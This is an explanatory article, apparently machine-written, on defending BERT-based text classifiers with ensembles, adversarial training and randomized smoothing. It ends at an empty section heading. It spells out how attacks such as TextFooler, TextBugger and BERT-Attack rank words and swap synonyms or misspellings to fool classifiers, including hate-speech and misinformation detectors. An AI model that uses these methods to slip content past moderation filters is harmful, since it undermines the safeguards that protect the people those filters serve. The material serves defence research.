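# Ensembles of language models as a defence against adversarial text

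## Adversarial text and the case for using several models

A text classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a piece of writing, such as spam or legitimate mail, or a positive or negative review. Many recent classifiers are based on BERT, a language model that Google researchers published in 2018, or on close relatives such as RoBERTa (the same design trained longer on more text) and ALBERT (a smaller version whose layers share their weights). They label ordinary text very well, but changing a word or a few letters can cause errors that no human reader would make, and a short program can find such changes automatically. Some defences replace the single model with an ensemble, which is a set of models or prediction heads, called members, whose outputs are combined by a rule into one decision. The hope is that an edit that causes an error in one member will not affect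 the others.

### From language model to classifier

BERT is pretrained on a very large body of text in which some of the words are hidden. Training adjusts the model's weights until it predicts the hidden words from their surroundings, so the text needs no human labels. The model splits text into word pieces, keeping common words whole and breaking rare ones into fragments. For each piece it computes a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the whole sentence. The usual base version has 12 layers, about 110 million weights and vectors of 768 numbers.

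To turn this into a classifier, an engineer adds one small layer on top. BERT places a special marker at the start of every text, and the new layer uses the marker's final vector h to compute one score, called a logit, per label, z = Wh + b. A softmax function then divides exp(z) for each label by the sum of exp(z) over all labels, which gives confidence values that add up to 1. Fine-tuning adjusts the new layer and the older weights together on labelled examples. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, fine-tuned BERT on AG News, a collection of short news items on four topics, and it labelled 94.6% of the test items correctly.

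That procedure does not force the model to treat two sentences with the same meaning alike. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a BERT classifier for film reviews that correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." as negative, but labelled it positive when "film" was changed to "films".

An adversarial text is a text that somebody has edited so that people read the same meaning but a model that labelled the original correctly now mislabels it. For a classifier f, an original x with true label y and an edited version x′, the attacker wants f(x′) ≠ y while Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε, where Sim is a similarity score between 0 and 1 and ε is the lowest score the attacker may accept. A second model usually computes Sim in place of human readers, and much of the disagreement over robustness figures comes from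 how well its scores match human judgement.

Classifiers of this sort still matter in content moderation. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that machine-learning models are widely used to detect hate speech, misinformation and extremist material, though it bases this on two earlier papers and not on a count of deployed systems. Users have a clear motive to attack these detectors, since they can reword a flagged post and try again. The paper also collects published results of attacks on BERT-type detectors, which vary a good deal with the task and the attack. Look-alike letters and invisible characters cut the accuracy of an ALBERT hate-speech classifier from 91.8% to 13.1%. Texts generated by a large language model got past HateBERT, a BERT variant for abusive language, 90.7% of the time, while similar rephrasing of misinformation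 got past a BERT classifier only 15.7% of the time.

### TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack

TextFooler, the attack that Jin and colleagues introduced in the same paper, has two stages and requires only the target model's predicted label and confidence values.

The program first ranks the words by importance. It deletes each word in turn, sends the shortened text to the classifier and records how far the confidence in the correct label falls. If a review scores 0.95 for "negative" and 0.60 without the word "dull", then "dull" has an importance of 0.35. If deleting a word changes the predicted label, the program also adds the rise in confidence for the new label, which moves that word up the list. It drops function words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them often makes the sentence ungrammatical.

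The program then goes down the list and tries to replace each word. It collects up to 50 nearest neighbours with a cosine similarity above 0.7 from a set of word vectors tuned to place synonyms close together. It discards candidates with a different part of speech. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and compares the result with the original using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate model that maps sentences to vectors. It drops candidates below the similarity threshold and runs the classifier on the rest. If any of them changes the label, the program stops and returns the one whose sentence is closest in meaning to the original. If none does, it keeps the replacement that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

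The search is greedy, meaning it never revisits a choice, but it still sharply reduces accuracy. On AG News it cut BERT's accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5%, changing 22.0% of the words and sending 357 queries per item on average. On IMDB film reviews, which are about 215 words long, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6% with only 6.1% of the words changed and 1,134 queries per review. When Jin and colleagues skipped the ranking and replaced the same share of words at random positions, BERT kept 80.8% accuracy on AG News. Most of the harm therefore comes from knowing which words matter, which the attacker learns from the confidence values. A defence that blurs those values can weaken the attack even if the underlying model is just as fragile.

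TextBugger, by Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), works mainly on spelling. It scores each sentence of a document separately, sets aside those whose own label differs from the document's, and starts with the sentence that carries the most confidence. Within a sentence it ranks words by deletion, much as TextFooler does. For each important word it then generates five "bugs":

- a space inside the word ("f oolish")
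- a missing letter ("folish")
- two neighbouring letters in the wrong order ("fooilsh")
- a look-alike or adjacent-key character ("fo0lish")
- a near neighbour in a set of word vectors ("silly")

TextBugger keeps whichever change lowers the classifier's confidence most. Misspellings work on older classifiers because these map every word outside their dictionary to a single "unknown" vector. In BERT, a misspelt word instead breaks into unfamiliar pieces. When Li, Ji and colleagues tried TextBugger on commercial sentiment services in 2018, it changed the label of every IMDB review it attacked on Amazon's and Microsoft's services, and of 70.1% of those it attacked on Google's. The services may have changed since then.

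BERT-Attack, by Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), uses one BERT model's ability to fill gaps in text to attack another. It ranks words by masking them, whereas TextFooler deletes them. To find replacements, it runs the original, unmasked text once through a pretrained BERT and takes the top predictions at each position, so the candidates fit the context, which a fixed list of synonyms cannot guarantee. It doesn't need a sentence encoder to check each attempt. On AG News it cut BERT's accuracy to 10.6% with 213 queries and 15.4% of words changed, better than TextFooler on all three measures. However, its replacements can change the meaning. The model may predict "bad" where the text has "good", since both fit the context, and the filter for antonyms covers only sentiment tasks. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, human judges gave the right label to 90% of the originals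 and 70% of the edited texts, so some of the edits counted as successes had changed the correct answer.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients. The white-box version of TextBugger ranks words by the derivative of the correct label's confidence with respect to each word, so it does not need to delete words to rank them. A black-box attacker can only send texts to the model and see what it returns, and each such request is a query. TextFooler, BERT-Attack and the black-box version of TextBugger all need confidence values, because they use drops in confidence to guide their changes. If a service returns only the label, the attacker has to find a text that crosses the decision boundary without any measure of progress.

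In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts text against another model and then sends it to the target, which may require no search on the target. The other model can be any public classifier or a copy of the target. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) describes attackers who query a model repeatedly, train a substitute on its answers and attack the substitute. Transfer is the central worry for an ensemble because members that share weak points will be fooled by the same text. Jin and colleagues found moderate transfer between BERT and older kinds of network.

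### Four measures and the formula that links them

Clean accuracy, C, is the share of unedited test texts that the model labels correctly. Accuracy under attack, A, is the share that it still labels correctly after an attacker has tried to change the label of each. Attack success rate, S, is the share of attacked texts, all of them labelled correctly beforehand, whose label the attacker manages to change. If one set of texts serves for all three, and a text that was wrong from the start stays wrong, then

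S = (C − A) / C, or equivalently A = C × (1 − S).

The fourth measure is the average number of queries per text. A higher average means the attack takes more resources, although longer texts also raise the average.

In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) report that an undefended BERT had a clean accuracy of 94.5% on AG News and 19.1% under TextFooler, with 317.4 queries per text. The formula gives an attack success rate of (94.5 − 19.1) / 94.5 = 79.8%. Their table lists 79.6%, because they measured clean accuracy on the full test set and everything else on a random 1,000 texts. Solving the formula for clean accuracy on that sample gives 19.1 / (1 − 0.796), or about 93.6%, so BERT must have labelled about 936 of the 1,000 texts correctly before the attack. Of those, 191 stayed correct and TextFooler flipped the other 745 or so.

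Papers use different denominators for the attack success rate. *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (2020) and *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) divide by the number of texts that the model labelled correctly before the attack. The 2021 paper explains that clean accuracy would otherwise confound the result. Goyal and colleagues divide by the number of adversarial texts that the attack generated. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) defines "adversarial accuracy" as 100 − S, where S is the success rate, which leaves out the texts that the model got wrong before the attack. For a model with 80% clean accuracy and a 50% success rate, this metric is 50%, while accuracy under attack is 40%.

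S and A can also rank two models differently. Suppose one model has 60% clean accuracy and 30% accuracy under attack, and another has 90% and 40%. The attack success rate is 50% against the first and about 56% against the second, but the second still classifies more attacked texts correctly. A paper that reports only the success rate can therefore make a poor classifier look robust.

### Why limits on the edits change the scores

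Jin and colleagues measured 12.5% accuracy under attack for BERT on AG News, and Li, Xu and colleagues measured 19.1%, with the same attack, the same kind of model and the same dataset. The trained models and test samples differ a little. A more important difference is that the later group bound the attacker by four limits:

- a sentence similarity of at least 0.84
- at most 50 candidate replacements per word
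- changes to at most 30% of the words on AG News, and 10% on the longer IMDB reviews
- at most 50 queries for each word of the text, so about 2,200 for an average news item

Loosening any one of these limits widens the search, and accuracy under attack falls or at best stays the same. Li, Xu and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they raised the number of candidates, then levelled off at around 50 candidates.

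Morris and colleagues asked people whether TextFooler's edits preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average answer was 3.28, nearer to "not sure" than to "agree". A grammar checker found that half of the edited texts had more errors than the originals. The researchers then kept the search the same but tightened its limits until judges agreed, on average, that the meaning was preserved. The new limits were a minimum similarity of 0.9 for swapped words and 0.98 for whole sentences, with no new grammatical errors. The attack's success rate against BERT dropped from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews. When they removed only the word-similarity limit, the rate on IMDB rose to 87.1%.

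They conclude that models like BERT are fairly robust to synonym swaps that truly keep meaning and grammar. That seems right for the attacks they ran, but greedy search misses some successful attacks. A genetic algorithm, which evolves many candidate texts at once, beat TextFooler's search under the same limits, both loose (95.0% against 91.1%) and strict (12.0% against 10.6%), though it used over 40 times as many queries. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on a model's real robustness, and an attacker who searches longer can only lower it. For that reason, *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, which notes that the field had no agreed protocol, sets no cap on queries.

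The right limits also depend on the attacker. Morris and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of someone who uploads a pirated document, whose readers know that somebody has altered it and do not mind. A hateful post is similar, because its author needs readers to get the message and a misspelling or a clumsy synonym does little to prevent that. Strict limits suit a forged essay better than they suit moderation. In either case, comparing two defences makes sense only when both faced the same attack under the same limits.

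### What a vote can and cannot do

Chai and colleagues give the usual argument for several members: attackers can easily exploit the weaknesses of a single detector, and different detectors have complementary strengths. How far that goes is partly arithmetic. Take three members, two possible labels and a majority vote. Let each member fail on a share p of the attacks, and let the failures be independent, so that one member's failure tells nothing about the others. The vote fails when exactly two members fail or when all three do:

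P = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

With p = 0.3, exactly two of the three members fail in 3 × 0.09 × 0.7 = 18.9% of cases and all three in 2.7%, so the vote fails 21.6% of the time, compared with 30% for a single member. With p = 0.6, the terms are 43.2% and 21.6%, so the vote fails 64.8% of the time, compared with 60% for a single member. The break-even point is 50%. Condorcet found the same for juries in 1785. A larger jury helps if each juror is more often right than wrong, and does harm if each is more often wrong than right. The table also gives two success rates that Li, Xu and colleagues measured for TextFooler on AG News, 79.6% against undefended BERT and 46.0% against the best of the eleven defences in their main comparison.

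| Each member fails on | Vote of three fails on | Vote of five fails on |
|---|---|---|
| 30.0% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| 46.0% | 44.0% | 42.5% |
| 60.0% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 79.6% | 89.2% | 93.9% |

Three ordinary BERT classifiers that failed at the measured rate, and did so independently, would be easier to defeat by majority than one. Even members as tough as the best defence in that comparison would gain only two points. Voting pays when the members are already fairly hard to fool, so an ensemble needs hardened members before the vote can add much. (With four labels, as in AG News, the sum comes out slightly kinder, because two members that fail may choose different wrong labels and leave a tie.)

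All of this assumes that the members fail independently, which is unlikely in practice. Suppose that in a share c of the attacks all members succeed or fail together, and in the rest they behave independently. The vote then fails on c × p + (1 − c) × P of the attacks. For p = 0.3 and c = 0.5 that is 25.8%, so half the benefit of voting is lost, and at c = 1 the vote fails on 30%, the same as a single member. Other patterns are possible. Three members that each fail on 30% of attacks could fail on entirely different texts, and the vote would never fail, or every successful attack could fool exactly two of them, and the vote would fail on 45%. The individual failure rates are the same in all these cases, so only testing the members on the same adversarial texts can show which pattern holds. There is reason to expect overlap, since members often share training data, a tokenizer and much of their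 pretraining.

Voting can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Li, Xu and colleagues tested SAFER, which runs one classifier over many randomly altered copies of the input and combines the answers. With the same classifier, accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 31.8% when they averaged the logits and 78.6% when they counted votes. Their explanation is that swapping one word barely changes the vote count, so a search that relies on small drops in confidence has nothing to follow and abandons the word. They recommend averaging to anyone who wants to show that a defence works, since good attacks on voting ensembles did not yet exist. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the particular defence, can instead search directly for texts on which a majority of an ensemble's members fail together.

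## FreeLB++ and InfoBERT: making each member harder to fool

A majority vote helps only when each member withstands more than half of the attacks, and an ordinary BERT classifier falls well short of that. The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked versions of its training data with the correct labels. Engineers can create these versions by editing the text or by shifting the word vectors that represent it inside the model.

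### Editing the texts or shifting the vectors

An engineer can train a model on edited texts by running an attack such as TextFooler on the training set, giving each edited text the label of its original and fine-tuning the model on the enlarged set. The attack supplies only a handful of the possible versions of each text. An AG News item has 44 words on average, and if each word had only five acceptable substitutes, the item would have 6⁴⁴ possible versions, more than 10³⁴. In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) added between one and four attacked versions of every training text in SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. Robustness improved until the training set reached around four to five times its original size, then levelled off. The engineer also has to decide in advance which attack to prepare for.

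The other approach alters the vectors that BERT looks up for each word piece before its first layer. Swapping a word changes these vectors, and a training program can imitate the swap by adding a small offset to them. The offset doesn't have to correspond to a real word, which makes the search much easier because vectors are continuous and calculus gives the direction in which the model's error rises fastest.

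### FreeLB and FreeLB++

FreeLB, by Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), builds on a standard objective that puts one optimisation inside another:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(X + δ), y) ]

X is the word vectors of a training text, y is its correct label and θ is the model's weights. L is the loss, minus the logarithm of the model's confidence in the correct label, so a confidence of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a confidence of 0.2 gives 1.61. The inner maximisation searches for the offset δ that raises the loss most while keeping its overall size ‖δ‖ within a bound ε. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss under these worst offsets, averaged over the training texts (the E).

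No formula gives the worst δ directly, so the program climbs towards it in steps:

δ ← Π( δ + α · g / ‖g‖ )

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, and α is the step length. The projection Π moves δ back to the edge of the permitted region whenever a step takes it outside. K steps require K forward and backward passes through the network, while ordinary training needs one.

FreeLB gets more out of those passes. The backward pass that yields g also yields the gradient for the model's weights at almost no extra cost, and the standard method discards it at every climbing step. FreeLB keeps these gradients, averages them over the K steps and updates the weights once. The model therefore trains on every point along the climb and not only on the last one:

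min over θ of E [ (1/K) Σₜ max over δₜ in Iₜ of L(f_θ(X + δₜ), y) ]

Iₜ is the region that δ can reach in t steps, and t runs from 0 to K − 1. The effect resembles training on a batch K times larger, which is why the method is called FreeLB, short for "Free Large-Batch".

Zhu and colleagues designed FreeLB to improve clean accuracy rather than security. It raised BERT's overall score on GLUE, a benchmark of nine language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4, which was mildly surprising because adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy in image recognition. They describe their attacker as strictly stronger than one who edits text, since it can move vectors to places that no word occupies. This is true only if the permitted region is large enough to contain the substitute words, and theirs was small. δ also cannot represent a misspelling that breaks one word into several pieces, because it has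 exactly one row for each piece of the original text.

Li, Xu and colleagues built FreeLB++ by removing the projection Π. The offset can then grow by up to α at each step, so the number of steps alone determines how far the search can reach. In one set of tests on AG News, accuracy under TextFooler was 30.5% with the usual bound of 0.01 and 45.8% with no bound. When they varied the number of steps, clean accuracy peaked at 5 steps and accuracy under attack at 30. They suggest that both declined beyond those points because the offsets no longer resemble the original text after very many steps, so the model trains on inputs unlike those it will see in use.

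### InfoBERT's two regularisers

A regulariser is a term in the training objective that rewards some property other than correct answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *InfoBERT*, added two of them to BERT's fine-tuning. Both use mutual information, written I(A;B), which measures how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B and is zero when the two are unrelated. Training tries to maximise

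I(Y;T) − nβ Σᵢ I(Xᵢ;Tᵢ) + γ Σⱼ I(Tⱼ;Z)

Y is the correct label, Xᵢ is the i-th of the text's n words, Tᵢ is that word's vector after the embedding layer, and T is all of those vectors together. Z is the final vector of the marker at the start of the text, used as a summary of the sentence. The constants β and γ set the strength of the two regularisers. The first term, I(Y;T), corresponds to ordinary fine-tuning, because reducing the usual loss raises a lower bound on it.

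The term with β, the information-bottleneck regulariser, penalises a vector for keeping detail about which word produced it. If "film" and "movie" have nearly the same vector, swapping one for the other has little effect. The I(Y;T) term stops the model from discarding detail it needs to predict the label. Wang, Wang and colleagues prove that the gap between performance on clean and attacked text is at most a constant plus terms that shrink as I(Xᵢ;Tᵢ) shrinks for both versions of the text. Compression does not reduce the constant, and the other terms include factors that grow with the number of possible vectors. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect some benefit but does not guarantee any particular accuracy.

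The term with γ is the anchored-feature regulariser, which sums over only some of the words. To choose them, the program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each word's vector and sorts the words by the size of that gradient. An attacker would target the words with the largest gradients, while those with the smallest, mostly function words and punctuation, hardly affect the answer. The program keeps a middle band, for example the words between the 50th and 80th percentiles, and training raises the mutual information between their vectors and Z. In a scathing review, "dull" might have the largest gradient and "the" the smallest, and the summary vector would then learn to rely on less conspicuous words that are also negative. Mutual information can't be computed exactly here, so a small network estimates it by learning to score the kept words against Z more highly than the rejected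 ones.

To test the method, Wang, Wang and colleagues ran TextFooler against an ordinary large BERT on 1,000 items from SNLI, a set of sentence pairs for the same task as MNLI. The ordinary BERT scored 0% on the edited items, InfoBERT 36.7%, FreeLB 46.6% and the two methods combined 50.8%. But the edits were chosen to fool the ordinary model, and attacking the hardened models directly would be a harder test.

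### The 2021 benchmark

Until 2021, researchers tested each published defence against their own choice of attacks, under their own limits. Li, Xu and colleagues applied eleven defences to the same BERT model and ran TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack directly against each one, under the four limits on edits and queries described earlier. Several defences train on lists of synonyms, and earlier papers had often given them the same list the attacker used. This benchmark used different sets of word vectors to build the defender's and attacker's lists, although the lists still overlapped a good deal.

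The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, in per cent, for the undefended model and seven of the defences. PGD is the standard method that FreeLB modifies. RanMASK works like SAFER, but it makes its altered copies by hiding words at random instead of swapping them for synonyms.

| Defence | AG News clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | IMDB clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
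| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Attacked texts added | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| PGD | 94.7 | 24.8 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| InfoBERT | 95.1 | 31.8 | 42.4 | 92.0 | 19.2 | 11.3 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 36.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

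FreeLB++ had the highest accuracy under attack in five of the six pairings of attack and dataset, with TextBugger included, and it did not reduce clean accuracy. The exception was BERT-Attack on AG News, where it did slightly worse than plain FreeLB. InfoBERT did about as well as FreeLB on the short news items but much worse on the long reviews. Adding attacked texts to the training data worked on AG News but did almost nothing against BERT-Attack on IMDB. This fits the coverage problem, since a review of about 200 words has far more possible versions than a news item.

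Attack success rates against FreeLB++ were below 50% for TextFooler and TextBugger on AG News and between 51.0% and 56.9% in the other four pairings of attack and dataset. If three independent members were each fooled by 56.9% of attacks, their majority vote would be wrong on 60.3%. So on long texts even the strongest model in the benchmark was not robust enough for voting to help, although it was much closer than an undefended BERT.

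### Attacks that the training left out

Adversarial training lowers the loss at the points its search visits but guarantees little about other points. Li, Xu and colleagues measured how much this matters by also testing some defences with access to the attacker's synonym list. SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 31.8% to 46.6%, and two other defences that rely on synonyms gained 11 and 16 points. A real attacker can use any list, so a score obtained with a shared list overstates the defence's robustness.

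InfoBERT's experiments include a larger shift between kinds of attack, tested on ANLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people wrote to mislead BERT and RoBERTa. Each pair has one of three labels, so guessing gets about a third right. After training on ordinary pairs only, a large RoBERTa scored 33.2%, or 34.4% with FreeLB and 36.2% with InfoBERT, all close to guessing. When the training data also included ANLI's own training pairs and another adversarial set, plain RoBERTa reached 53.7% and the best combination 58.3%. The adversarial training data added about 20 points, and the more elaborate objectives added fewer than five more.

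Every member of an ensemble can share the same weakness. If they all train against TextFooler, they may all remain vulnerable to the same human-written trick, and voting can't correct a mistake they all make.

### What the training costs

Wang, Xiao and colleagues timed several defences on one graphics card, using five gradient steps for each method that relies on gradient ascent. Training took 2.6 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning with FreeLB, 3.3 times with PGD and 3.8 times with InfoBERT. None of the three slowed the finished classifier down. Wang, Wang and colleagues had reported that InfoBERT takes a third to a half less time to train than FreeLB, but their version left out FreeLB's gradient ascent and needed only one gradient step to choose its words. The later timing probably includes the ascent.

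FreeLB++ at 30 steps needs 30 forward and backward passes for each weight update. Training an ensemble this way multiplies the computation by the number of members, and a defender may have to repeat it to cover a new attack.

### Removing the dominant direction

Wang, Xiao and colleagues avoid the climb altogether. Their module, PuRe, sits after BERT's last layer, where a text of n word pieces has become a matrix X with n rows and 768 columns. The rows tend to share one dominant direction, the first principal component v₁, along which frequent words such as "the" line up. PuRe subtracts it:

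X ← X − (X v₁) v₁ᵀ

The term X v₁ measures how far each row extends along v₁, and the subtraction removes that much. The remainder is spread more evenly over the other directions. The hypothesis is that attackers exploit the dominant direction, so removing it leaves them fewer weak spots. An averaging step without trainable weights then combines the rows into one vector for the text. The whole model is fine-tuned as usual, but this takes about 1.2 times as long.

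On the full SST-2 test set, with the attack library's default settings, accuracy under TextFooler was 6.3% for plain BERT, 8.3% for InfoBERT, 10.8% for FreeLB and 30.4% for PuRe. PuRe lowered clean accuracy from 92.1% to 90.9%. The comparison leaves out FreeLB++, which won the 2021 benchmark, and all three attacks date from 2021 or earlier. PuRe helped less on Qwen2.5, a more recent text-generating model, where accuracy under the same attack was 9.1% with PuRe and 5.7% without. Removing the top three components raised the 9.1% to 13.2%.

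Their ablations, which remove or change parts of the method, make the explanation less convincing than the headline figures. On SST-2, removing the component without the special averaging step gave only 10.3% accuracy. PuRe also computes v₁ with a fast approximation that uses random numbers. On MRPC, a set of sentence pairs labelled as paraphrases or not, the random version kept 17.2% accuracy under TextFooler, while the exact version kept 3.9%, barely above the 2.3% of an undefended BERT. Wang, Xiao and colleagues suspect that the randomness makes attacks harder to craft. If so, part of the gain may come from noisy confidence values that mislead the attacker's search. An attacker could send each text several times and average the answers to reduce the noise, but they did not test this attack.

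### Training the members to differ

The methods described so far harden one model at a time, and members hardened the same way may still fail on the same texts. Two regularisers from 2019 act on the whole ensemble instead.

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, compare the members' gradients. For member i, the gradient ∇ₓJᵢ is the direction in which a small change to the input x raises that member's loss fastest. If two members' gradients point the same way, one change hurts both. The regulariser takes the cosine similarity CS of every pair, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions, and combines them into the Gradient Alignment Loss:

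GAL = log Σ exp( CS(∇ₓJₐ, ∇ₓJ_b) ), summed over all pairs a < b

The exponential gives the most weight to the pair of members with the most similar gradients. Training minimises the members' average loss plus λ · GAL, with λ = 0.5 in the tests. For three members, GAL is 2.10 if their gradients are identical and 1.10 if they are at right angles. Its minimum is 0.60, when the gradients are 120 degrees apart, because three gradients cannot all point in opposite directions.

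They tested five-member ensembles of image classifiers only against transfer attacks, in which the attacker trained a separate ensemble on the same data and crafted images to fool that one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Diversity Training raised accuracy under one gradient attack from 10.2% to 50.0% but lowered clean accuracy from 88.9% to 84.0%. When the attacker could change the pixels three times as much, accuracy rose only from 6.3% to 11.7%. Training on attacked images did better than Diversity Training at both strengths, and the two combined did best.

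Later work found the gradient condition incomplete. *LOTOS* (2024), a paper on training robust ensembles, describes a 2021 result that the gradients must also change slowly as the input changes. Otherwise, two members whose gradients differ at x may have similar gradients at the attacked input nearby. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes newer variants that return to adversarial training, either against a range of public models or with faster, weaker attacks combined with diversity in the members' internal representations.

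Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, work on the members' outputs. Take a member's confidence values for all L labels, drop the one for the correct label and scale the remaining L − 1 numbers to a vector of length 1. The vectors of all K members form the columns of a matrix M, and the ensemble diversity is

ED = det(MᵀM)

ED is the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span. It equals 1 when they are all at right angles and 0 when two of them coincide. Suppose two members each give a news item 0.7 for the correct label, "sports". If one puts its remaining 0.3 on "business" and the other on "world", ED is 1. If both put it on "business", ED is 0, and an edit that lowers their confidence in "sports" would probably send both to the same wrong answer.

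Training minimises the sum of the members' losses minus (a · H(F) + b · log(ED)), a bonus that Pang and colleagues call the Adaptive Diversity Promoting regulariser. F is the average of the members' confidence values, and H is its entropy, which is high when the confidence is spread out. The constants a and b weight the two terms. The entropy term is needed because without it the best solution puts all confidence on the correct label, which leaves no wrong-label scores to spread apart.

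With three image classifiers on CIFAR-10, the regulariser raised accuracy under a white-box gradient attack from 23.4% to 48.4% and increased training time by about 10%. It made each classifier less accurate on clean images but the ensemble slightly more accurate. These results come from standard attacks, and *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that Pang and colleagues did not try its adaptive black-box attack.

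Both papers tested only images, and either regulariser is hard to apply to text. Every image classifier in an ensemble sees the same pixels, so their gradients are directly comparable. BERT and RoBERTa split a sentence into different pieces and give those pieces different vectors, so their gradients have no common coordinates. The Gradient Alignment Loss would apply directly only to members that share a tokenizer and word vectors, and those members are also the most likely to share weaknesses. Adaptive Diversity Promoting can be applied to mixed members, but only if there are at least as many wrong labels as members. Otherwise the determinant is always zero and its logarithm is undefined. AG News has four labels, so it allows at most three members. Spam filtering and positive-or-negative sentiment have only one wrong label, which rules out the regulariser for any ensemble.

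## Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble, RSMI and DiffuseDef: one model voting over altered copies

One classifier can supply all the votes in an ensemble, in place of several hardened models. A program makes many randomly altered copies of the input, runs the classifier on each copy and combines the answers. Researchers usually call this randomized smoothing, a name from image recognition, where the random change is noise in the pixels.

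If f is the trained classifier and Z a random copy of the text X, the vote share of label c is

g(X, c) = P( f(Z) = c )

and the ensemble outputs the label with the largest share. Even a short text has far too many possible copies to check them all, so the program draws a sample and counts.

The method works because an attack depends on exact words. Suppose the classifier f mislabels 2% of the possible rewordings of a review. A search like TextFooler's will probably find one of them, but they barely affect a vote over random rewordings. If the attacker swaps "dull" for "drab" because "drab" misleads the classifier, most copies will have some other synonym in that place. The benefit disappears if the random changes leave the attacker's edit in every copy.

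The random change can affect the words, the vectors that represent them or the values in the model's hidden layers.

### SAFER: how a margin becomes a guarantee

In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) alter the words and prove a limit on what an attacker can achieve. They give each word two lists of substitutes. The attacker's list contains the words an attacker may swap in, which are those whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the original. The defender's list is wider and contains the K nearest words (100 by default) among all those that a chain of synonyms links to the original. To make a copy, the program replaces each word independently with a random word from its defender's list. They also train the classifier on texts altered in this way.

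For each word x, let q_x be the share of its defender's list that also appears in the defender's list of a permitted substitute, taking the substitute with the least overlap. If the attacker may change every word, then

q_X = 1 − ∏ q_x, multiplied over all the words of the text

and no combination of permitted swaps can change any label's vote share by more than q_X. The reason is that the original text and the edited one can produce many of the same copies, with the same probability, and f gives the same answer whenever it receives the same copy. Only the remaining copies, a share of at most q_X, can vote differently. The label therefore cannot change if

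g(X, y) − g(X, y_B) − 2q_X > 0

where y is the leading label and y_B the runner-up. Ye and colleagues show that nobody can improve this bound from the vote shares alone.

For example, a model might label a scathing film review as either positive or negative. Two of the review's words have overlaps of 0.95 and 0.90, and the others overlap completely, so q_X = 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.145. Of 5,000 copies, the model labels 4,600 negative and 400 positive, a vote of 92% to 8%. In the worst case, the attacker shifts 14.5 percentage points from negative to positive, which leaves 77.5% to 22.5%, so the label is still negative.

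The 5,000 copies only estimate the true shares, so the program also subtracts an allowance for sampling error:

2 × √( (ln(1/δ) + ln L) / 2n )

Here n is the number of copies, L the number of labels and δ the accepted risk of a false certificate. With δ = 0.01, as in the paper, the allowance is 4.6 points, and the review keeps a safe lead of 50.4 points. If the vote were 3,250 to 1,750, the lead would be 30 points and the attacker could remove 29. The remaining point would be less than the allowance, so there would be no certificate. The label might still be safe, but proving it at the same vote shares would take about 106,000 copies.

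Reviews have hundreds of words, and a product of hundreds of overlaps would normally be close to zero. The design of the defender's lists prevents this. If a chain of synonyms has no more than K members, every word in it has the same defender's list, so q_x = 1 and swapping one for another doesn't affect the vote. A larger K makes this true of more words but also moves the copies further from the original meaning. Ye and colleagues measured the trade-off on IMDB with a small convolutional network, an older and simpler design than BERT. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the ensemble labels correctly with a guarantee.

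| K | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

With BERT, certified accuracy on IMDB reached 87.35%. On Amazon product reviews, which have five labels, the small network reached only 24.9%, though this was higher than the best earlier method's 14.0%.

The proof needs synonymy to be symmetric, so that if "drab" can replace "dull" then "dull" can replace "drab". A moderator may receive a text that somebody has already edited, and symmetry means that a certificate for the received text also covers the original. The certificate guarantees that both texts get the same label, but not that the label is correct.

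The proof assumes that the attacker only substitutes words from the list. SAFER's 39.5% under TextFooler on IMDB in the 2021 benchmark doesn't contradict the certified 87.35%, because TextFooler used a different list. The benchmark's main comparison also averaged logits, while the theorem applies to vote counts.

### Edits that the list leaves out

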